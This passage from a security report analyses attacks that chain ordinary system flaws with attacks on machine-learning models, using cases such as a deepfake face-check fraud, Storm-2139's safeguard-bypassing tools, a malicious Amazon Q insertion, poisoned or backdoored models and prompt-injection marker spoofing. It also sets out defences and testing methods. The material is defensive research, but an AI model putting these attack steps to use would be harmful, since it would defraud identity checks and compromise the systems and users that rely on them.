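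| Model attack only | 7 | Mutated ransomware samples on VirusTotal; abuse of Microsoft's Tay chatbot; identity fraud against ID.me; phishing pages with altered logos; the ProKYC deepfake tool; malware containing a prompt injection; mass copying of Claude's abilities |
| Both | 3 | Hijacked cameras at a Chinese tax office; the Storm-2139 group; the Amazon Q extension |
| AI used as a tool but not attacked | 2 | The SesameOp and LAMEHUG malware |

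By this rule, attackers chained the two in 3 of 18 incidents. A different rule could give a count from one to four. Strict definitions of "model attack" and "system flaw" would exclude the Amazon Q and camera cases, and ProKYC would be added if its users feed their fake videos into an app through a software flaw.

The proportion is also weak evidence about attacks in general, because the catalogue collects notable cases, not a representative sample. For example, it omits the attacks on Ultralytics and LiteLLM, which would both belong in the first group. MITRE also rates techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized, and Cunningham (2026) describes a new filter for this rating. But MITRE rates each technique separately, so the ratings don't show how often attackers combine two.

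### Three chained attacks

The costliest of the three was a fraud against a tax office in Shanghai that identified users by their faces. Two people bought identity details and high-definition photographs on an online black market and registered accounts in the victims' names. They then needed to get past the face check:

1. They bought cheap customised phones and obtained modified versions of Android and a virtual camera app, which passes a prepared video to other apps as if it came from the phone's camera.
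2. They used other software to turn the photographs into videos with realistic movements such as blinking.
3. They showed these videos to the face-recognition model, which accepted them.

The fraudsters used their access to send invoices from a shell company. They began in 2018 and collected $77 million. The system flaw was that the service accepted whatever the phone presented as its camera feed, and the model attack was the video that passed for a living person. MITRE credits the report to a security team at the Chinese company Ant Group and cites a newspaper article. MITRE's account covers every step of the attack but not how often the model rejected a video. In a fact sheet, MITRE calls the fraud an "adversarial attack", but nothing in the account suggests that the fraudsters knew the model's weights or calculated a gradient.

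The identity-verification company iProov later reproduced this kind of attack in an exercise, using face-swapping software against identity checks on phones. According to Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC*, the attacker replaces the camera's live feed in software. (KYC, or "know your customer", is the financial industry's term for identity checks.) Some checks require the user to turn their head or make other movements, but current deepfake tools can imitate these too, according to SecurityBrief UK. Criminals can buy such tools. Researchers at Cato Networks found one on sale, ProKYC, which produces forged identity documents and matching selfie videos. Its sale suggests there is demand, but doesn't show how many frauds have succeeded.

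In the second case, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources and used them to enter accounts for generative AI services. It also built tools that bypassed the services' safeguards, and its users produced illegal content, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. The group needed both the credentials to reach the services and the tools to get content that the services would normally refuse to produce. The evidence comes from Microsoft, which took civil action against the group.

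In the third attack, someone used a GitHub token with excessive permissions in July 2025 to add code to Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers. The code was supposed to start the assistant on the user's computer and instruct it to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version four days later, but a syntax error stopped the code from running. The attacker hardly needed the model, since someone who can add code to a program can also make it delete files directly.

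No attacker in the 18 incidents stole a model file to prepare adversarial examples or changed the weights of a model in use. Researchers have carried out the first attack from start to finish. Microsoft's red team used a valid account to enter the network of an internal Azure service, then found and copied out the model file and training data. It used the copy to prepare adversarial examples offline, then sent them to the working service and achieved its goal. Another exercise used a much smaller software flaw. Proofpoint's email filter left its model's scores in message headers, which let researchers train an imitation and write emails that the real filter accepted.

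### The case that attackers rarely need the model

The ShadowRay attacks are a good test of what attackers do when they could easily attack a model. Ray is a framework for spreading AI work across many computers. One of its interfaces runs any job it receives without requiring a login, and some companies had left it open to the internet. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, considers the missing login requirement a design decision because it intends Ray for protected networks. The security company Oligo found that attackers had been exploiting exposed clusters for at least seven months, and valued the affected machines at almost $1 billion.

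The clusters were running companies' production AI systems and also held access tokens for Hugging Face. An attacker could have used these tokens to replace a company's models, but MITRE lists this only as a possibility. Oligo actually found cryptocurrency miners and reverse shells, which are connections that let an attacker control a machine remotely.

Attackers on Hugging Face behave similarly. Kellas and colleagues summarise earlier research on malicious pickle models there, which found code that collects details about the victim's system, steals credentials or opens a reverse shell. One study they cite found that the rate of malicious uploads had risen fivefold in a year. In the Hugging Face incident in MITRE's catalogue, the files could not be used as models, because loading failed after the malicious code had run. The attackers used the model files only to deliver code, much as Schneier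 predicted in 2020.

Real attacks on models also tend to be simple. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a position paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), argues that there is abundant evidence of this and draws on three case studies from industry. MITRE describes one incident from this work, in which the makers of phishing pages altered brand logos by hand. The changes fooled a commercial detector's logo-recognition model, but other parts of the detector still caught the pages.

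The ID.me fraud was even less technical. One man obtained forged driving licences with photographs of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig for each selfie. He filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefit in California and received at least $3.4 million. The face comparison was correct, since both pictures showed the same man, but the check on the licence failed to detect the forgery.

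Apruzzese and colleagues also found no concrete evidence that a real attacker had ever used gradients to evade an intrusion detector, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited this finding in May 2026. But Square Attack showed that attackers can find adversarial examples without gradients, by random search, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that real attackers might use this kind of search. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (Demetrio, Biggio and Roli, 2022) describes a genetic algorithm that works in a similar way on Windows malware, and some of the altered files also evaded commercial products. Although this was research rather than crime, it shows that the title of the 2023 paper claims less than "real attackers don't attack models". Seven of the 18 incidents in the table are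 attacks on models alone.

Research exercises are poor evidence of what criminals will do. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases from MITRE's catalogue and well-known papers. It argues that in some of them a real attacker would not have achieved anything worthwhile, and that in others it is unclear who would want to carry out the attack.

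The incidents suggest that an attacker's motive determines whether they attack the model. Someone who wants computing power or passwords can stop after the break-in. The Shanghai fraudsters also had to attack the model, because they could get the money only if it decided in their favor. Likewise, a thief who breaks into the warehouse's inference server to mine cryptocurrency has no need to attack the detector, but one who wants to climb the fence undetected does.

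### Why an altered model might not appear in the records

The opposing argument is that the records mostly contain attacks that somebody noticed. A cryptocurrency miner slows down a machine and increases the bill, but a backdoor in a model gives no such sign. If a backdoored detector misses an intruder, its owner may blame an ordinary error.

In an exercise called PoisonGPT, researchers at Mithril Security edited a language model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name that differed from the original's by one letter. On a standard test, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%. The VirusTotal incident, by contrast, came to light because somebody submitted so many variants of one ransomware program in a short time that researchers at McAfee investigated. Many of the files did not work, but several security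 companies had begun to classify them as ransomware. The attacker remains unknown, and might have escaped notice by submitting the files more slowly.

Attackers have opportunities to combine the two. Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private container registries, which store packaged software, exposed on the internet. About 70% allowed outsiders to change their contents, and the registries held more than 1,000 different AI models. The researchers did not find that anyone had altered a model.

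Investigators can also discover a break-in and still miss the model attack. In an invented example, attackers break into 200 AI systems and alter the model in 20 of them. Victims discover half of the break-ins, including 10 of those 20. If investigators compare the model with a clean copy in only one case in ten, they will find about one altered model. A catalogue would then record 99 attacks as "system flaw only" and one as chained, which suggests a rate of 1% when the true rate is 10%. The same error could affect a case like ShadowRay, since MITRE's account does not mention anyone checking the companies' models for changes.

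This argument explains why hybrid attacks could be more common than the records suggest, but it is not evidence that they are. Several kinds of evidence could help to settle the question:

- **Checks after break-ins.** Investigators could compare every model on a compromised system with a trusted copy and publish the result even when they find nothing. If attackers altered the model in 1% of break-ins, the probability of finding no altered models in 300 independent cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean result would therefore make a rate above 1% unlikely.
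- **Decoys.** Researchers could expose a realistic cluster containing a model and a registry token, then record whether intruders change the model or only install a miner. This would mostly attract opportunists, so it would say less about an attacker with a particular target.
- **Criminal markets.** Regular sales of backdoored models, or of access to a company's model files at a higher price than ordinary access, would suggest that criminals have found a use for them.

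The records so far show only that attackers have used hybrid attacks to deceive models for immediate gain. Secret changes to deployed models are possible, but MITRE's catalogue contains no confirmed case of criminals making them.

### What cheaper exploits change

AI models are making it easier to develop exploits, the inputs or programs that take advantage of the flaws in an attack chain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes this from finding the flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit development, and estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Earlier models could rarely write exploits that ran code of the attacker's choice, but Mythos Preview often could. Its successor, Mythos 5, was modestly better.

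The gain in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for finding flaws, so the increase may be partly due to more people looking for them. Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw in curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data.

Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both reported that Mythos Preview also combined low-severity bugs into serious exploits. Scoring each bug separately can hide this risk. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. However, according to the journalist Tom Quinn, the institute could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

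An invented example shows how faster exploit development affects the effort a hybrid attack takes. It assumes that AI makes this step ten times faster and changes nothing else.

| Work | Days before | Days after |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | 10 | 10 |
| Developing the exploit | 20 | 2 |
| **Break-in alone** | **30** | **12** |
| Attacking the model | 10 | 10 |
| **Whole chain** | **40** | **22** |

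The whole chain takes 45% less work, so more attackers can carry it out. But the break-in alone takes 60% less, so a thief who only wants passwords has even less reason to continue to the model. This mainly helps attackers who need a wrong answer from the model and previously could not manage the break-in. AI may also reduce the work of attacking the model, since preparing a backdoor or an adversarial example is largely programming, but the tests that Epoch AI combined do not measure this.

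Easier exploit development would have made little difference to the incidents in MITRE's chained group, because the attackers used a virtual camera, exposed credentials and a token with too many permissions, none of which requires a sophisticated exploit. It should matter more for flaws like those in inference servers. The Trail of Bits employee found two ways to crash Triton but could not turn either into code execution, which is the step at which Mythos Preview improved most.

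## Testing and protecting the whole chain

A company that finds ten flaws in its camera system can rarely fix them all at once, so it needs to know which ones an attacker could combine. Security teams use attack graphs for this. An attack graph lists the steps an attacker could take and connects two steps when the first yields something the second requires.

The table describes such a graph for the warehouse, assuming that the attacker has already joined its network.

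| Step | Requires | Yields |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alter the camera's frames | A camera feed without authentication | Control of the pictures |
| 2. Copy the model file | A file store that anyone on the network can read | The weights |
| 3. Insert an adversarial example | Control of the pictures, and the weights | A missed intruder |
| 4. Send a malformed picture | Control of the pictures, and a bug in the decoder | Control of the server and the alarm |
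| 5. Upload poisoned training pictures | An image store that accepts uploads from anyone | A missed intruder with a yellow umbrella, after the next retraining |

An attacker can silence the alarm in three ways: through steps 1, 2 and 3 together, through steps 1 and 4, or through step 5 alone. Closing the file store blocks only the first path, and fixing the decoder blocks only the second. Authenticating the camera feed blocks both, so it is the best single repair, although the poisoning path remains. Counting paths this way assumes they are all equally likely. If uploading pictures is much easier than getting between the camera and the server, securing the image store should come first.

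### Adding models to MulVAL

MulVAL, an open-source program, builds attack graphs automatically. It collects facts from network scanners and vulnerability databases, then applies rules to them. One rule is that an attacker can run code on a machine if a program there has a remotely exploitable flaw and the attacker can reach that program over the network.

Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, point out that MulVAL treats training data like any other file. Its attack graph therefore shows no further steps for an attacker who can change the data, although the change could affect a model's decisions on another machine. The researchers added facts about which data each model learns from, where the files are and whether the model retrains regularly, as well as rules for attacks on models. Under one rule,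 an attacker who can read a model file gains knowledge of the model, which other rules can then use.

Their review covers 21 attack techniques: five ways to make adversarial examples, eight kinds of poisoning and eight attacks that reveal the model or its data. To rank them, eight experts compared attributes of the attacks in pairs, judging, for example, whether it is harder to obtain data resembling the training data or to control what a sensor records. The experts agreed fairly well (0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1). They considered access to the deployed model file the hardest to obtain.

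Model extraction through queries received the highest severity score, 8.0. Adversarial examples found using only the model's predicted label scored 7.9, white-box ones 6.9, and poisoning attacks between 5.6 and 6.8. Bitton and colleagues explain that poisoning scored low because the attacker must be able to write to the training data, but a system flaw may provide that access. The scores are therefore a better guide to attacks on the model alone than to hybrid attacks.

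The researchers then tried the extended program on a small invented network, where it found two ways to make a model give a wrong answer. In the first, the attacker poses as a customer and uses ordinary queries to search for an adversarial example. In the second, a hybrid attack, the attacker takes over a web server, uses it to reach the training database, changes the data through SQL injection and waits for the model's hourly retraining.

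To estimate the risk of each path, Bitton and colleagues multiplied the probability of each exploit by a number for the harm:

- queries only: 0.61 × 0.33 ≈ 0.20
- hybrid attack: 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 ≈ 0.10

They concluded that the company should start with the first path, because the hybrid attack does more harm but needs more exploits to succeed. They used 0.35 as the probability for the poisoning attack's "low" performance, but the formula printed in the paper gives 0.71. With that value, the hybrid attack would score 0.203 and the query attack 0.201, which would reverse the order. The formula is probably a misprint, since an attack that performs poorly should have the lower probability. But all the probabilities were converted from labels such as "low" and "medium", and nobody carried out either attack. The case shows that the program can represent a hybrid attack, but it provides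 little evidence about which path is more dangerous.

MulVAL also finds only attacks that somebody has written rules for. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (Tayouri, Baum and colleagues, 2022) compared the existing rules with MITRE's catalogue of conventional attack techniques and found gaps. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) added rules for applications in which several language models work together, and tried them on a trip planner and an email responder. It also started a database of language model vulnerabilities, because no standard one existed.

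Language models can help to write the rules, with mixed results so far. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) describes a test on 54 web-hacking exercises. For every exercise, at least one graph reached the attacker's goal. In 28 exercises, the graphs covered all the real vulnerabilities, but the reported averages imply that coverage in the other 26 averaged only about 4%. On average, 83.9% of the paths were irrelevant, so someone still has to check which of the proposed chains work.

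### A joint test of the camera system

A joint test follows one chain from the system flaw to the final decision. For the warehouse, the testers would need a copy of the system and permission to attack its training data and model files as well as its servers. They could proceed as follows:

1. **List every hand-off,** from the training pictures to the siren. For each one, the testers note who can read the data, who can change it and what the receiving program checks. The list should include the developers' computers. OWASP's *Development-time threats* warns that outside software used to train a model may give an attacker access to the training data.
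2. **Measure the baseline.** The testers play ordinary recordings through the complete system and count how often it misses a person. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends such a check before attacks on AI agents, because otherwise testers cannot distinguish a safeguard that failed under attack from one that never worked.
3. **Attempt the system flaw** and write down exactly what access it gives. At 20 frames a second, for example, a man-in-the-middle has about 50 milliseconds to alter each frame.
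4. **Send a harmless marker,** such as a white square, and confirm that it reaches the model. If it does not, a failed attack later on will reveal nothing about the model's robustness.
5. **Attack the model using only the access gained.** Testers who can change frames but have not obtained the weights must work with a stand-in model or with queries.
6. **Play the altered recordings** and count the missed people again. The testers should also play the clean recordings with their interception device connected but changing nothing, because the device might delay or degrade the pictures.
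7. **Fix one link and repeat the test.** This shows whether the repair breaks the chain or the attacker can get around it.

The testers should also try the simplest attack that the same access allows, such as replaying footage of an empty yard, to see whether an adversarial example is worth the extra effort.

| What to record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Hash of the model file, software versions and settings | Others can repeat the test on the same system |
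| Access gained at each step, with the time and number of attempts | Shows how much work the attack takes |
| Each picture as it left the camera and as the model received it | Shows where the picture changed |
| The model's score, the alarm and the guard's reaction | A lower score matters only if it changes what happens |
| Hand-offs that nobody tested | Prevents readers from assuming they are safe |

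### Four misses against 31

Suppose that one run is one person walking past the fence. The detector misses 4 people in 200 clean runs, or 2%, and 31 in 200 altered runs, or 15.5%. The attack appears to raise the miss rate by 13.5 percentage points, but another 400 runs would give a slightly different result. The standard error, which measures this variation, is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 200 + 0.155 × 0.845 / 200) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 points.

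The 95% confidence interval, which extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, runs from 8.1 to 18.9 points. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for small counts such as 4, gives 8.2 to 19.3. Both intervals are entirely above zero, which is good evidence of a real effect, but its size is uncertain.

A much smaller test could easily be inconclusive. With 20 runs of each kind, similar rates might produce no misses in the clean runs and three in the altered ones. Even if the attack had no effect, all three misses would fall in the altered runs about 12% of the time.

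The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Two hundred frames of one person on one night are closer to a single run than to 200, so the testers need different people, clothes, distances and weather. They also need the result of the test with the interception device idle. If the detector missed 5 people in those 200 runs, the alterations caused most of the increase. If it missed 25, the device itself probably caused most of it.

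The 15.5% applies only once the attacker controls the feed. If the interception works in 15 of 20 attempts and the system otherwise behaves normally, the miss rate over all attempts is

0.75 × 15.5% + 0.25 × 2% ≈ 12.1%.

An intruder would still set off the alarm about seven times in eight. The warehouse's owner might accept the remaining risk, but the operator of a prison or an airport might not.

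### What combined reviews have found

The broadest published review of both conventional and AI-specific vulnerabilities covers 25 popular open-source AI projects, including safetensors, Diffusers and Ray. Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security company Ada Logics, carried it out from late 2024 with funding from Alpha-Omega, which supports open-source security. They checked each project's development practices and spent four hours reading its code. They do not say which project had which flaw.

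The reviewers found ten AI-specific vulnerabilities in about 100 hours of reading. Only one of the vulnerabilities the projects had disclosed in the previous two years fell into an AI-specific category, which suggests few people had looked for such flaws. Some of the ten are debatable. In one case, a document uploaded by a user could make a chatbot give harmful health advice, but the reviewers could not point to a faulty line of code.

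Another finding involved both an ordinary programming error and prompt injection. An application combined all messages into one text and used special markers to separate users' messages from the developers' instructions. It did not remove these markers from users' input, so an attacker could end a message early and add text that looked like the developers' instructions. Removing the markers from users' input would fix the programming error but would not prevent prompt injection in general.

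Two other vulnerabilities arose because applications downloaded data for training or for a model's prompt without checking it. None of the 25 projects verified a signature, a checksum or the origin of such data. Conventional practices were also weak:

| Practice | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic search of the code for security flaws | 19 projects had none |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 20 projects had some, and 5 had at least 100 |
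| Policy for reporting security flaws | 16 projects had none |
| Fuzzing | 2 projects had tests, but neither ran them continuously |

The reviewers added continuous fuzzing to one project written in a language without automatic memory protection. The fuzzing found nearly 50 bugs, at least 10 of which affected security. The reviewers spent four hours reading each project, which is only enough to find the more obvious flaws, and they examined code instead of working products. The review therefore shows that the parts of hybrid attacks are common in these projects, but not how many complete chains an attacker could carry out.

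Detailed reviews are scarce. Trail of Bits lists only two public AI assessments, those of YOLOv7 and safetensors.

### Whether current guidance asks for chained tests

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* (2025) sorts 32 tests into four layers: application, model, infrastructure and data. The model layer includes a test for adversarial examples, and the infrastructure layer includes one for supply-chain tampering. Each test's title names a single kind of problem. A team could complete all 32 without using the access gained in one test to carry out another, although it could plan a combined test when working through the guide's chapter on threat modelling.

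OWASP's separate advice on AI security testing goes further for some systems. It tells testers of AI agents to combine attacks on the model with conventional application testing, because the two together are more effective than either alone. For systems that retrieve documents, it recommends a chained test of whether instructions planted in a document can make the model take an action. For predictive models such as the warehouse's detector, it lists adversarial examples, model theft and poisoning as threats to test "beyond conventional security testing", but does not explain how to connect these tests with conventional ones.

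*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST taxonomy from the first section, states that securing AI systems will require defences from both fields, but it contains no test procedure. The guidance therefore calls for chained tests of agents and document retrieval, but a team testing a camera system has to design its own tests.

### Which protections break the most chains

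The best order for protections depends on which chains a system faces. The table lists nine chains for the warehouse. The last applies only if a language model also summarises each night's footage and can delete recordings.

| Chain | Evidence | Protection that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adversarial example inserted into the camera feed | Researchers have shown the parts separately | Authenticated connection |
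| 2. Malformed picture inserted into the feed, leading to control of the server and a changed model | Similar server takeovers are known; the change to the model is inferred | Authenticated connection or isolated decoder |
| 3. Training pictures altered during download | Inferred from the YOLOv7 review | Authenticated connection |
| 4. Model file altered during download | Inferred | Authenticated connection or verified file |
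| 5. Model replaced under an abandoned account name | Code execution shown; the backdoor is inferred | Verified file |
| 6. Model replaced between upload and deployment | Replacement and theft of another model shown; the backdoor is inferred | Verified file |
| 7. Pickle file that changes the model as it loads | Shown from loading to altered output | Restricted loader |
| 8. Backdoor that appears only after conversion | Changed behaviour shown; the backdoor is inferred | Behaviour test after conversion |
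| 9. Sign at the fence that tells the language model to delete footage | Invented, but similar to the image-scaling attack on Gemini CLI | Limit on what the output can trigger |

**Authenticated connections** break four of the nine chains. Each device needs a key or certificate that someone must install and renew, and some older cameras and hospital systems do not support authentication. It also cannot detect a false scene in front of a camera, or a dataset link whose domain has a new owner.

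**Verifying model files** breaks three of the chains. The developers record the hash of the model they tested, or sign the model, and the server refuses any other file. They have to repeat this after every retraining and conversion, and they need a trustworthy hash for the first download. A model with a valid signature can still contain a backdoor from poisoned training data.

Isolated decoders and restricted loaders break two links in the attack chain. An isolated decoder runs in a separate environment without access to the model or the network, so an attacker who takes it over can do less damage. Isolation uses extra memory and adds the time needed to pass each picture between programs. It does not stop a pickle file from changing the model it contains, so the loader must also restrict what the file can do. PickleBall, one such loader, rejected most of the genuine YOLO models in its tests.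 Storing models as safetensors instead of pickle files would avoid the problem.

**Behaviour tests after conversion** stop one attack chain, and only if the test pictures include the trigger. They must be run on the final form of the model, after any rounding of its weights. Vassilev and colleagues mention backdoors that, in theory, no test can detect. The tests are still worthwhile because they also catch accidental conversion errors, but they lengthen each release.

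**Limits on what a model's output can trigger** break only the last chain. The warehouse could require a guard's approval before the language model deletes anything, though this would take some of the guard's time. Such a limit does not help when the detector misses an intruder, because the harm comes from the lack of an alarm and there is no action to block. A second sensor, such as an infrared beam across the fence, could raise the alarm independently, but it would cost money and add false alarms.

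For a chatbot, this order would be nearly reversed. Attacks such as EchoLeak arrive through channels that accept text from strangers, so limits on the chatbot's output matter more than encryption and file checks.
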